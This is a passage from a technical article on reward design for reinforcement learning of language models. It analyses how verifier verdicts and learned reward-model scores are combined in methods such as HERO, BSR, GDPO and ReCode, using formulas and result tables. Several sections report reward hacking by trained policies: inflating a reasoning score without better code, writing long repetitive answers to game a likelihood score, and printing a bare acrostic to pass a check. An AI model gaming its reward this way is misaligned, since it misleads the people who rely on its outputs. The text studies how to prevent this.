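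For finished attempts, this formula is equivalent to the weighted sum with w = 0.5. The reward is v + s, which is twice that sum, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of two. Shum and colleagues therefore trained at the edge of the ordering condition, with the same nominal weight that gave Tao and colleagues a gain of only 0.4 points. But the scorer Shum and colleagues used outputs probabilities, so its scores were already on the same scale as the verdict. They had also chosen it for its ranking and calibration.

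The combined reward resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and a reward from tests alone resolved 51.8%. That is a difference of 15 issues, from one attempt at each, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks (figures in percent):

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
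|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Scorer only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward gained between 1.5 and 2.5 points over tests alone on these four, and it improved faster during training. The scorer may not account for all of the gain. The paper describes the tests-only reward as a 0/1 signal, so it may not have penalized unfinished attempts. If it didn't, the penalty in the combined reward may explain some of the difference.

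The last row shows how badly training can go with a poor scorer. This scorer had learned from only 5,000 attempts and was worse at both ranking and calibration. But the policy in that row trained on the scorer's output alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage would remain if the same scorer were part of the sum. The tests would correct some of its mistakes in mixed groups, but its ranking would still determine the update in uniform groups.

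An offset can also depend on the prompt. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with a penalty for responses that passed the formal check but had a reward-model score below a threshold set for each prompt. The threshold that gave the most consistent gains on the instruction-following test ruIFEval was the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. Raw reward-model scores have no meaningful zero, but this threshold gives each response a reference score on its own prompt. Using the reference as a threshold affects GRPO training because it determines which responses are penalized, whereas subtracting it from every score would have had no effect.

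## Confining the score to a band set by the verdict

A fixed weight or offset keeps every pass above every fail only if the designer knows how widely the scores can spread. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the structured rule that beat every weighted sum Tao and colleagues tried, doesn't require that knowledge. It rescales the scores within each group so that fails fall in a narrow band around 0 and passes in a narrow band around 1. Tao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released HERO in October 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026.

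### From scores to rewards

HERO first splits the group by verdict. Within each part, it finds the lowest and highest scores and places every response between them:

u_i = (s_i − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here s_i is the reward model's score, and ε has the same role as in GRPO's formula. The lowest-scoring response in each part gets u = 0, and the highest gets a value just below 1. The reward is then

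- −a + 2a × u_i for a fail
- (1 − b) + 2b × u_i for a pass

A fail therefore gets a reward between −a and a, and a pass gets one between 1 − b and 1 + b. The paper allows a and b to be anything up to 1, but the bands overlap unless a + b is less than 1. The main experiments used 0.05 or 0.1 for both.

Here is a group of four with a = b = 0.05, ignoring ε:

| Verdict | Score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from verdicts alone |
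|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 | 1.05 | +1.09 | +1 |
| Pass | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 | +1 |
| Fail | 7 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Fail | −2 | −0.05 | −1.09 | −1 |

The better fail has a higher score than the weaker pass, but its reward is 0.9 lower. The scores shift each advantage by only about a tenth. By squared advantage, the scores account for 1% of the update and the verdicts for 99%.

### Why the band width cancels in a uniform group

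Now suppose all four responses fail, with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The rewards are −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05, which are small compared with the gap between a pass and a fail. But GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, about 0.037, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With a = 0.2, the rewards and their standard deviation would both be four times as large, so the advantages would be the same.

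The band width cancels for the same reason as the score's weight in a weighted sum. In any uniform group, HERO's reward is a straight-line function of the score, R_i = c + m × s_i, and the band width enters only through the constants c and m. Subtracting the mean removes c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes m:

A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

These are exactly the advantages the group would get if the reward model's score were the whole reward. So with this division, HERO follows the verdicts almost entirely in mixed groups and the scorer entirely in uniform ones, and the second kind of update is as large as the first. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes such a setup. The four advantages then become about ±1.16 and ±0.39, still whatever the band width.)

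Without the division, the band width matters again. The all-fail group's advantages would be ±0.05 and ±0.017, and its update would be about 7% as large as the mixed group's.

Rescaling also prevents a guard like StructReward's from detecting near-ties. After rescaling, scores of 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.003 would have the same standard deviation of 0.037, which is large enough to pass the guard, unless ε were similar in size to the differences between the scores. A designer who wants such a guard therefore has to apply it to the raw scores.

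How much harm this does depends on the scorer's noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts with a reward model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a creative-writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference with pass/fail rewards in mathematics.

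Pass/fail rewards are safer because their standard deviation is either zero or not very small. In a group of eight, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5 whenever the verdicts differ, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out. That paper trains recommender models on the share of people who named an item. With such fractional rewards, an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40.

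### What a lone pass receives

If only one response in a group passes, its score is both the minimum and the maximum, so u = 0 and the response gets 1 − b, the lowest reward in its band, however high its score. A lone fail likewise gets the lowest reward in its band, −a.

With narrow bands this hardly matters. If a = b = 0.05, a group with one pass and three fails with evenly spaced scores gets rewards of 0.95, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The pass then has an advantage of +1.73, the same to two decimals as with verdicts alone. With wider bands, a good fail can end up above the group average. If a = b = 0.1 and a group of eight has one pass, one high-scoring fail and six fails tied at the bottom, the rewards are 0.9 for the pass, 0.1 for the high-scoring fail and −0.1 for each of the others. The mean is 0.05, so training slightly reinforces the high-scoring fail. When a = b, preventing this in every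 group with a pass requires a to be below 1/(2G − 2), where G is the group size. That limit is 0.071 for a group of eight and 0.033 for a group of sixteen.

Other designs leave a lone response's reward alone. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) asks a judge to rank only the responses that passed and sets the bonus to zero if there is just one. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do the same on both sides of the verdict. Their method for coding agents, BSR (Behavioral Self-Rewarding), has no separate reward model. Instead, the policy compares pairs of its own attempts that got the same verdict, looking at summaries of what each attempt did and at a reference solution. BSR turns these preferences into scores and computes

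R_i = v_i + a_v × q_i

where v_i is the verdict, q_i lies between −1 and 1, and a_v is the half-width of the band for that verdict. The two half-widths must add up to less than 1, which keeps every pass above every fail.

BSR is also meant to ignore small differences. It standardizes the scores within each part of the group and sets any within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean to zero. At the paper's main setting, four evenly spaced fails then get +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. This ignores middling attempts, but it doesn't detect when all the attempts in a group are about equally good, because the standardization has already stretched their differences. If one of eight failed attempts stands out and the other seven are tied, the standout oddly gets no bonus, because BSR subtracts the average of the attempts outside the ignored zone and the standout is the only one there.

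### A weight for each prompt

HERO's second component gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt and σ̄ is its running average over training, the weight is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

The idea is that widely spread scores mark a prompt where the responses really differ, while similar scores suggest there is little to learn.

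The paper gives two sets of constants. The main text uses w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2.0 and k = 5, while the appendix uses w_min = 0.4, w_max = 3.0 and k = 6. A prompt whose σ is half a point above average counts about three times as much as one whose σ is half a point below under the first set, and 5.5 times as much under the second.

A larger problem is where the weight goes. The heading in the ICLR version calls the method "advantage reweighting", but the equation multiplies the reward:

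R_final = w × R

All responses to a prompt share the same w. Multiplying their rewards by w multiplies both their distances from the mean and their standard deviation by w, so GRPO's division cancels it:

(wR_i − w × mean(R)) / (w × std(R)) = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

This happens in both mixed and uniform groups. If the prompt weight were implemented exactly as written, with the division, it would have only a negligible effect, through GRPO's own ε.

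Yet adding the weight raised accuracy by 1.2 points on the easy-to-verify tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. The code may apply the weight to the advantages, as the heading suggests, or the runs may have skipped the division by the standard deviation. The gain could also be partly chance. The cause is unclear because the paper gives no formula for the advantages and its lists of training settings don't mention the division. Anyone reimplementing HERO with standard GRPO should apply the weight after computing the advantages. A weight of 0.5 would then halve the all-fail group's advantages from ±1.34 and ±0.45 to ±0.67 and ±0.22, which would also give some protection against near-ties.

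### Results on two models

Tao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base with groups of eight and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base with groups of sixteen. They first gave each model a short round of supervised training on its own correct answers. They then used three training sets of 2,000 mathematics problems each. The easy-to-verify set contained problems whose generated solution had passed the rule checker, the hard-to-verify set contained problems whose solution had failed, and the mixed set took half from each. A solution can fail because it is wrong as well as because the checker can't parse it, so the hard-to-verify set probably includes problems that are just difficult.

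The table shows percent accuracy. In each pair, the first number is the average over four easy-to-verify tests. The second is the average over HardVerify-Math and a set of about 750 textbook problems, both graded by a language model.

| Model and training set | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
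| Qwen, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, which is the best evidence in its favor. Qwen also learned faster with HERO. When trained on easy-to-verify data, it passed 80% on the MATH500 test by step 30, compared with about step 300 when trained with the verifier alone.

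The individual gaps are less certain. Both runs began from the same model, but the accuracy curves for HERO and the verifier alone start at 72.8% and 69.2%, so a gap of 3.6 points can appear on this test before any training. The main table is steadier on the easy-to-verify tests, where it averages over eight sampling seeds, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, with one response to each, though its largest gain, from 61.0% to 73.2% for Qwen with easy-to-verify training data, is too big to be sampling error alone. OctoThinker trained on the same data did worse on HardVerify-Math with HERO than with the verifier alone (28.4% against 31.6%), and HERO's higher average for that model came entirely from the textbook problems. One baseline may also contain a copying error, because Qwen's results with the reward model alone are the same after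 hard training as after mixed training on all four easy-to-verify tests.

Training Qwen on the hard-to-verify set with the verifier alone left its accuracy on the easy-to-verify tests slightly below the 48.2% it started with. Most groups of answers probably failed completely, so Qwen learned nothing from them. If the runs used GRPO's division, HERO's training signal on those prompts came mostly from the reward model, and Qwen finished only 1.7 and 2.8 points higher with HERO than with the reward model alone. Relying on the reward model this much is risky if such prompts dominate, because training on its score alone eventually collapsed on problems like these.

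Some of HERO's advantage may come from compensating for a verifier that rejects correct answers. Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen on pass/fail verdicts from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the mixed training set, the resulting model scored 58.0% on the easy-to-verify tests and 63.3% on the hard ones, within a point of HERO on both. With easy-to-verify training data, HERO scored 3.9 points higher on the easy tests and 3.8 points higher on the hard ones. So when many fail verdicts are doubtful, a better verifier may bring much of the same benefit without a band.

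### Which parts of the band matter

Tao and colleagues tested HERO's design choices in ablations on Qwen, mostly with the easy-to-verify training set. The "hard-to-verify" column in the ablations matches the results for HardVerify-Math alone, not the average of the two hard tests. Full HERO scores 73.2% in that column and 66.3% on the two-test average.

HERO and BSR both tested whether the score is more useful among failed outputs or passed outputs. BSR used Qwen3-14B as the policy and SWE-bench Verified as the test. The last column gives the share of issues solved at least once in three attempts. All figures are percentages.

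| Where the score counts | HERO, easy tests | HERO, HardVerify-Math | BSR, average accuracy | BSR, solved in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.4 | 62.2 | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| Passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Fails only | 61.4 | 68.4 | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 | 33.1 | 44.6 |

Ranking failed responses helped more than ranking passing ones in both experiments. One likely reason is that an all-fail group can contain near misses and correct answers the verifier wrongly rejected, and a good scorer can reinforce those. In an all-pass group, responses with below-average scores get negative advantages even though they are correct.

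Using bands for both passes and fails improved HERO further, but for BSR it added comparisons without raising accuracy and lowered the share of issues solved in three attempts. A designer could reasonably start with a band for fails only and add one for passes if the verifier can't measure some quality, such as clear code.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the ranking itself by replacing the bonuses with random ones in the same range. Average accuracy was then 30.9%, about the same as with no bonus, and the share solved in three attempts fell to 42.8%. Part of BSR's gain may still come from the reference solution that the policy sees while judging, since a scorer without one would have less information.

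HERO's best band width depended on the training data:

| a and b | Easy training set: easy tests / HardVerify-Math | Mixed training set: easy tests / HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0 / 73.2 | 56.4 / 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 60.3 / 69.8 | 58.8 / 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 59.4 / 68.6 | 58.1 / 69.6 |

Tao and colleagues suggest that wider bands help when there are many uniform groups because they create more variation within each group. This can't be the reason with GRPO's division, because width then has no effect in uniform groups. Width could still affect training through mixed groups. In the first example above, raising a and b from 0.05 to 0.2 would increase the scores' share of the update from 1% to 14% and lower the weaker pass's advantage from 0.90 to 0.56. But most of the differences in the table are small enough that chance could also explain the pattern.

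Replacing the 7-billion-parameter scorer with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy-to-verify tests and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on HardVerify-Math. The paper concludes that the gains come mainly from how HERO combines the signals. Another possibility is that the larger model doesn't rank this policy's responses any better, which would be easy to check by comparing the two scorers' AUC within prompts.

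### Normalizing each signal separately

The band width cancels because GRPO normalizes after the two signals have become one number. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) computes a separate advantage for each reward, multiplies each by its weight and adds them:

A_i = w_1 × (r_1,i − mean(r_1)) / std(r_1) + w_2 × (r_2,i − mean(r_2)) / std(r_2)

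It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps updates from growing as a designer adds rewards. This step divides every response's sum by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative size of updates for different prompts.

Suppose the verdict has a weight of 1 and the score a weight of 0.1. In the all-fail group with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the verdicts contribute nothing and the scores contribute ±0.134 and ±0.045. In a group with two passes and two fails, the verdicts alone contribute ±1. The scorer's update on the all-fail group is now about a tenth the size of the verifier's update on the mixed group, as the designer intended.

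GDPO still stretches near-ties between scores, though the score's weight limits the effect. It also doesn't automatically keep passes above fails. In a group of eight, standardized scores can differ by up to 4, while the standardized verdicts for a pass and a fail always differ by at least 2. The score's weight must therefore be less than half the verdict's to guarantee that passes stay above fails.

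In experiments with several rewards, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, perhaps because the correctness reward's range was six times as wide and outweighed the format reward. Removing the division can therefore bring back the problem of mismatched scales, although HERO's bands avoid it by fixing the range of both signals.

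The weights still didn't fully control what the model learned. In a mathematics experiment that rewarded both correct answers and responses under 4,000 tokens, halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, with either GRPO or GDPO. Staying under the limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the policy learned to do that first even with the lower weight.

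All the rewards in these experiments came from rules and tests. A reward model adds noise that such rewards don't have, so GDPO's advantage may not carry over to a verifier paired with a learned scorer. A less drastic alternative is to keep HERO's single reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. An all-fail group's small rewards would then stay small as long as the batch also contained plenty of mixed groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports mixed results for batch-wide scaling in its recommender experiments, so it should be tested before it is adopted. Training on fractional rewards kept improving with a batch-wide scale, while one run with per-group scaling diverged. But on a 2-billion-parameter model, per-group scaling gave better results once the researchers also controlled response length.

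## Counting the score only after the check has passed

HERO gives failed responses a narrow band so that the scorer can still rank them. A stricter rule ignores the scores of failed responses altogether. With v as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and s as a score between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = v + c × v × s

where c is the largest possible bonus. A fail gets 0 however high its score, and a pass gets between 1 and 1 + c. This is a multiplicative gate, because multiplying the score by the verdict removes it from every failed response. It needs scores that are never negative. With c = 0.5, a raw reward-model score of −3 would give a pass a reward of −0.5, less than a fail.

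The gate gives every pass a higher reward than every fail, but training can still make a correct response less likely. Suppose the score's weight, c, is 1 and a group of eight contains six passes with a score of 1, one pass with a score of 0, and one fail. The rewards are 2 for each of the six, 1 for the weaker pass and 0 for the fail. The mean is 1.625, so the weaker pass gets a negative advantage. To keep every pass from getting a negative advantage in any group of size G that contains a fail, c must be at most 1/(G − 2), or about 0.167 for a group of eight.

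### How ReCode scores reasoning

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this gate to code generation, using a method that first circulated as Posterior-GRPO. The policy writes its reasoning and its program in separate blocks. Unit tests check the program, and a reward model scores only the reasoning.

To train the reward model, the team had a larger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write out the reasoning for each problem and then produce an improved version and a degraded version. The improved version corrected factual errors, cut irrelevant steps or filled logical gaps. The degraded version introduced such faults, for example by misstating a constraint or dropping a key step. This gave three versions in a known order of quality. The reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, learned from all three pairings to score the better version higher.

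Fan and colleagues also built a test from real attempts at coding problems. It has 219 pairs of one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning, and two people checked every pair. The reward model preferred the sound reasoning in 62.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, and a reward model trained on numerical ratings scored 57.7%. The reward model is therefore a fairly weak scorer, and 62.6% may overstate its accuracy, because the same model wrote both the training pairs and the test attempts. When a second model wrote half of the training pairs, accuracy fell to 55.3%. Fan and colleagues suspect that mixing two writers made the training signal noisier, but the reward model may also have partly learned one writer's style.

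### ReCode's gate and the runs without it

The full reward is f + v + v × s, where f is 1 for a correctly formatted response and v is 1 only if the program passes every test. A well-formatted fail therefore gets 1, and a well-formatted pass gets between 2 and 3. Here is a group of four with this gate and with plain addition, f + v + s:

| Verdict | Reasoning score | Gated reward | Advantage | Added reward | Advantage |
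|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.8 | 2.8 | +1.35 | 2.8 | +1.31 |
| Pass | 0.2 | 2.2 | +0.58 | 2.2 | +0.33 |
| Fail | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.96 | 1.9 | −0.16 |
| Fail | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.96 | 1.1 | −1.47 |

With plain addition, well-written reasoning almost cancels the penalty for a program that doesn't work.

Fan and colleagues compared ReCode with GRPO on the verifier and format rewards alone. All figures are percent accuracy.

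| Policy and tests | Before training | Verifier only | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, code average | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics average | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The gains are similar on all three policies, and they don't come from longer answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the 7B coding model generated 23.4% fewer tokens with ReCode than with the verifier alone. The mathematics result is the weakest of the three. Accuracy on MATH500 didn't change, and more than half of the average gain comes from AIME 2024, where the difference between 26.7% and 33.3% is two problems out of 30.

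The team also ran 500 training steps with two looser rules, the plain addition in the table above and a rule that multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, and plain addition did worst. Under plain addition, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while accuracy stagnated, so the policy had learned to raise its reasoning score without writing better programs. With the gate, the score rose slowly and accuracy also improved.

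This is good evidence against adding an exploitable score at full weight. It doesn't show that a gate beats a narrow band like HERO's, because under the plain sum a failing response could get as much reward for its reasoning as a passing response got from the tests. The choice of scorer mattered too. A general reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with the same gate, even though its accuracy on the 219 pairs was almost the same, at 61.6%.

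### How large the bonus should be

*StructReward* uses the same gate for problems that combine text and images, with much more weight on the steps. Its step score comes from matching rules, not a trained model, but the arithmetic would be the same for a learned scorer. Each problem has a reference solution, and the step score is the share of the response's intermediate results that match it in order. The reward is

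R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

where "right" is 1 for a correct final answer and "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. For three well-formatted, consistent responses with five steps each, this gives:

| Response | Steps matched | Reward | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, strong steps | 5 of 5 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
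| Right answer, weak steps | 1 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Wrong answer, strong steps | 4 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The gate leaves the wrong answer with only its credit for format. Otherwise, it would outscore the right answer, whose steps are weak.

The steps are worth up to 0.86, more than three times the 0.25 for a right answer and far above the limit of one sixth derived earlier for groups of eight. *StructReward* acknowledges that valid solutions lose credit when they take a different route from the reference, but with steps weighted this heavily, they can also get a negative advantage. If six responses in a group of eight follow the reference exactly, one reaches the right answer by another route and matches one step in five, and one is wrong, the different route gets an advantage of −1.15, so training would discourage a correct method. The full pipeline improved average accuracy by 3.6 to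 4.4 points on three model sizes, but it also included supervised training and other exercises. No run removed the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

A gate can also control several scorers at once. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, describe Argos, a system in which a language model chooses scoring tools to suit each response. One tool checks whether the image coordinates mentioned in the reasoning really fall on the objects named. Another asks a larger model how probable the answer is given the reasoning. With accuracy a, grounding score g and reasoning score q, the reward is

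- a if a is below a threshold, which the team set to 1
- (a + g + 0.1q) / 2.1 otherwise

A wrong answer gets 0 under a pass/fail accuracy check. A right answer gets 0.48 if its grounding and reasoning scores are both 0, and 0.75 if they are 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging the scores instead of adding them keeps the maximum at 1 however many scorers the designer includes, but each new scorer reduces the reward for being right.

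In a small ablation, Tan and colleagues removed the scores one at a time. The average over eight benchmarks was 53.3 with both scores, 52.5 without the reasoning score, and 52.3 with accuracy alone. The reasoning score accounted for 0.8 of this one-point gain despite having only a tenth of the weight, which suggests some of the gain is chance. They didn't test the same scores without a gate.

### Requiring a minimum score from passing answers

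A designer may only need to reject the useless answers among those that pass, not rank them all. This need is common in instruction following, where a program can check a constraint such as a word limit but not whether the response answers the question. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such checks alone. Its score on the constraint test IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggested adding a reward model to restore the balance between the two.

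The team behind *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* saw an extreme case. A system instruction required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies if one in five does. The model printed the seven letters on separate lines and nothing else, which could satisfy the check. The team's remedy was the penalty described earlier, based on a reward-model threshold for each prompt. If V is the verifier's reward, the final reward is

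- V + 1 if V is positive and the score is above the threshold
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and the score is at or below the threshold
- V if the answer fails

With V = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a good pass gets 2, a poor pass gets 0.5 and a fail gets 0. The order is right, but a poor pass is much closer to a fail than to a good pass. If V can also be a fraction, a poor answer with V = 0.4 gets −0.1, which is less than a complete fail gets. A designer who gives partial credit should use a smaller penalty.

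On ruIFEval, the 8-billion-parameter model satisfied 76.5% of individual instructions before reinforcement learning and 80.2% after training with a threshold from the much larger model. Thresholds from the model's own earlier answers and from reference answers gave 79.3% and 79.1%. A penalty from a language-model judge gave 76.4%, but a simple length penalty gave 79.4%, so the evidence for the larger model's threshold is weak. The test also measures only whether answers obey the constraints, and the penalty was meant to fix a different problem. On two tests of general quality, the 32-billion-parameter version improved from 92.5 to 94.9 on one and fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the other.

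Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested more directly whether a gate protects quality. Their score was the average log-likelihood of the answer under a frozen copy of the original model, given the request but not the constraints. An answer that ignores the request should therefore score low. To earn any bonus, an answer had to satisfy at least one constraint, which is a looser gate than requiring all of them. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, with a language model rating quality from 1 to 10.

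| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Fixed bonus above a minimum | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Fixed bonus within a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The growing bonus made quality even worse than the verifier alone did. The model learned to write long, repetitive answers, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. So a gate keeps a good score from making up for a failure, but the policy can still game the score among answers that pass. Giving a fixed bonus for scores above a minimum reduces the incentive, because higher scores earn nothing extra. Quality still fell until Yoon and colleagues also gave zero reward to answers that scored above an upper limit, which they set from the original model's answer to the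 same request without constraints. With this protection, however, the model gained only 6.6 points in constraint satisfaction instead of 19.2.

They also tried a fixed bonus for answers that a language-model judge scored above its average. On two other models, a judge with 30 billion parameters led to slightly higher quality than the likelihood range did (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but constraint satisfaction was two to three points lower. The quality comparison is biased toward the judge, because the final evaluation used the same grading prompt.

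### Scaling a noisy outcome by the quality of the reasoning

The roles can also be reversed, so that the learned score controls how much the objective result counts. This makes sense when the result is accurate but depends heavily on luck. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick stocks from daily news. The objective signal, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the market's. A language-model judge rates, from 0 to 1, whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The semantic score, s, is the average of these three ratings.

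Simply multiplying r by s works for gains but backfires for losses. A loss of 4 with a score of 0.9 gives −3.6, while the same loss with a score of 0.1 gives only −0.4, so the policy does better by reasoning badly when it expects to lose. In the experiment, the average score under this rule was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones. Sun and colleagues therefore used different multipliers:

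- r × (0.5 + s) for a gain
- r × (2 − s) for a loss

A gain of 4 now gives 5.6 with a score of 0.9 and 2.4 with a score of 0.1. With the same scores, a loss of 4 gives −4.4 and −7.6. Better reasoning always raises the reward, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. Even a lucky gain with a score of 0 keeps half its value, so this is only a partial gate.

The team trained on Chinese stocks and tested on the following four months of Chinese and US data, with five random seeds:

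| Reward | Chinese return | Chinese score | US return | US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Sum, r + 2s | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Scaled return | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone greatly lowered the reasoning score, and scaling prevented this. But scaling didn't clearly improve investment returns. The scaled model's Chinese return was about the same as with returns alone, and on US stocks every trained model earned less than the untrained one. The scaled model's US return also had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across seeds, which was larger than its lead over the other trained models. The higher reasoning scores are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model was trained on that score.

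### What the gate costs when answers fail

If the learned score counts only when the verifier passes a response, a correct answer that the verifier wrongly fails gets no reward for being correct and no credit from the scorer, even if the scorer rated it highly. If other responses in the group pass, training makes the correct answer less likely, and the bonuses on those responses raise the average its reward is compared with.

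Groups in which every response fails still provide no learning signal, just as with the verifier alone. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the score also makes no difference in a group with one pass, because scaling up the only nonzero reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The score therefore matters only in groups with at least two passes. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 6% of groups of eight meet that condition. A gate is therefore a poor way to help a policy with its hardest prompts, and works best on prompts the policy already solves often.

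Fan and colleagues' analysis of 33,146 coding attempts gives an idea of how much information this discards. They kept only attempts whose program followed the stated reasoning, and had a language model judge whether that reasoning was flawless. The model found no flaw in 34% of the failed attempts, some of which may have needed only a small fix, such as adding a missing import. It also found flaws in 62% of the attempts that passed, so a scorer still had plenty of differences to detect among passes. In the ablations of HERO and BSR, scoring only the fails helped more than scoring only the passes, which suggests that scores are more valuable on failed attempts.

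Making the verifier's own result more detailed can recover some of this signal. Fan and colleagues combined ReCode with separate rewards for failed tests, runtime errors and compilation errors, a scheme taken from an earlier method, StepCoder. These rewards can distinguish between failed programs without using the scorer. After 400 steps, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 27.1%, compared with 25.3% for ReCode alone and 24.1% for the more detailed verifier rewards alone. The improvement came mostly from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.6%. On hard problems, where all-fail groups are most common, accuracy fell from 9.7% to 6.9%.

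## Consulting the scorer only when the verdicts are uninformative or in doubt

A gate that counts the score only after a pass gives no help on prompts where every response fails. A fallback instead uses the verifier alone when its verdicts are useful and the learned scorer when they aren't. Designers have used the scorer in three cases: when every response to a prompt failed, when a rule-based verifier couldn't determine whether an answer was right, and when it rejected an answer that might be correct. In the first case, the scorer has to rank wrong answers. In the other two, it has to assess whether a single answer is correct, so designers use a language-model judge that can see the reference answer.

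### Step scores when every response fails

*VeriGate* applies a fallback to whole groups. Its rule has three branches:

- If some responses pass and others fail, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the scorer.
- If every response fails, a process reward model supplies the advantages.
- If every response passes, the group produces no reward-driven update.

HERO also relies on its scorer in all-fail groups, but it gives each response a single score and uses the scorer in every other group too. VeriGate gives each step of a solution its own advantage. If r_ij is the score for step j of response i, VeriGate first adds up the scores from that step to the end of the solution:

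c_ij = r_ij + r_i(j+1) + … + (score of the last step)

The sum gives a step credit for what it leads to, so an unremarkable step that opens the way to good ones does well. VeriGate then compares each sum with all the others in the group:

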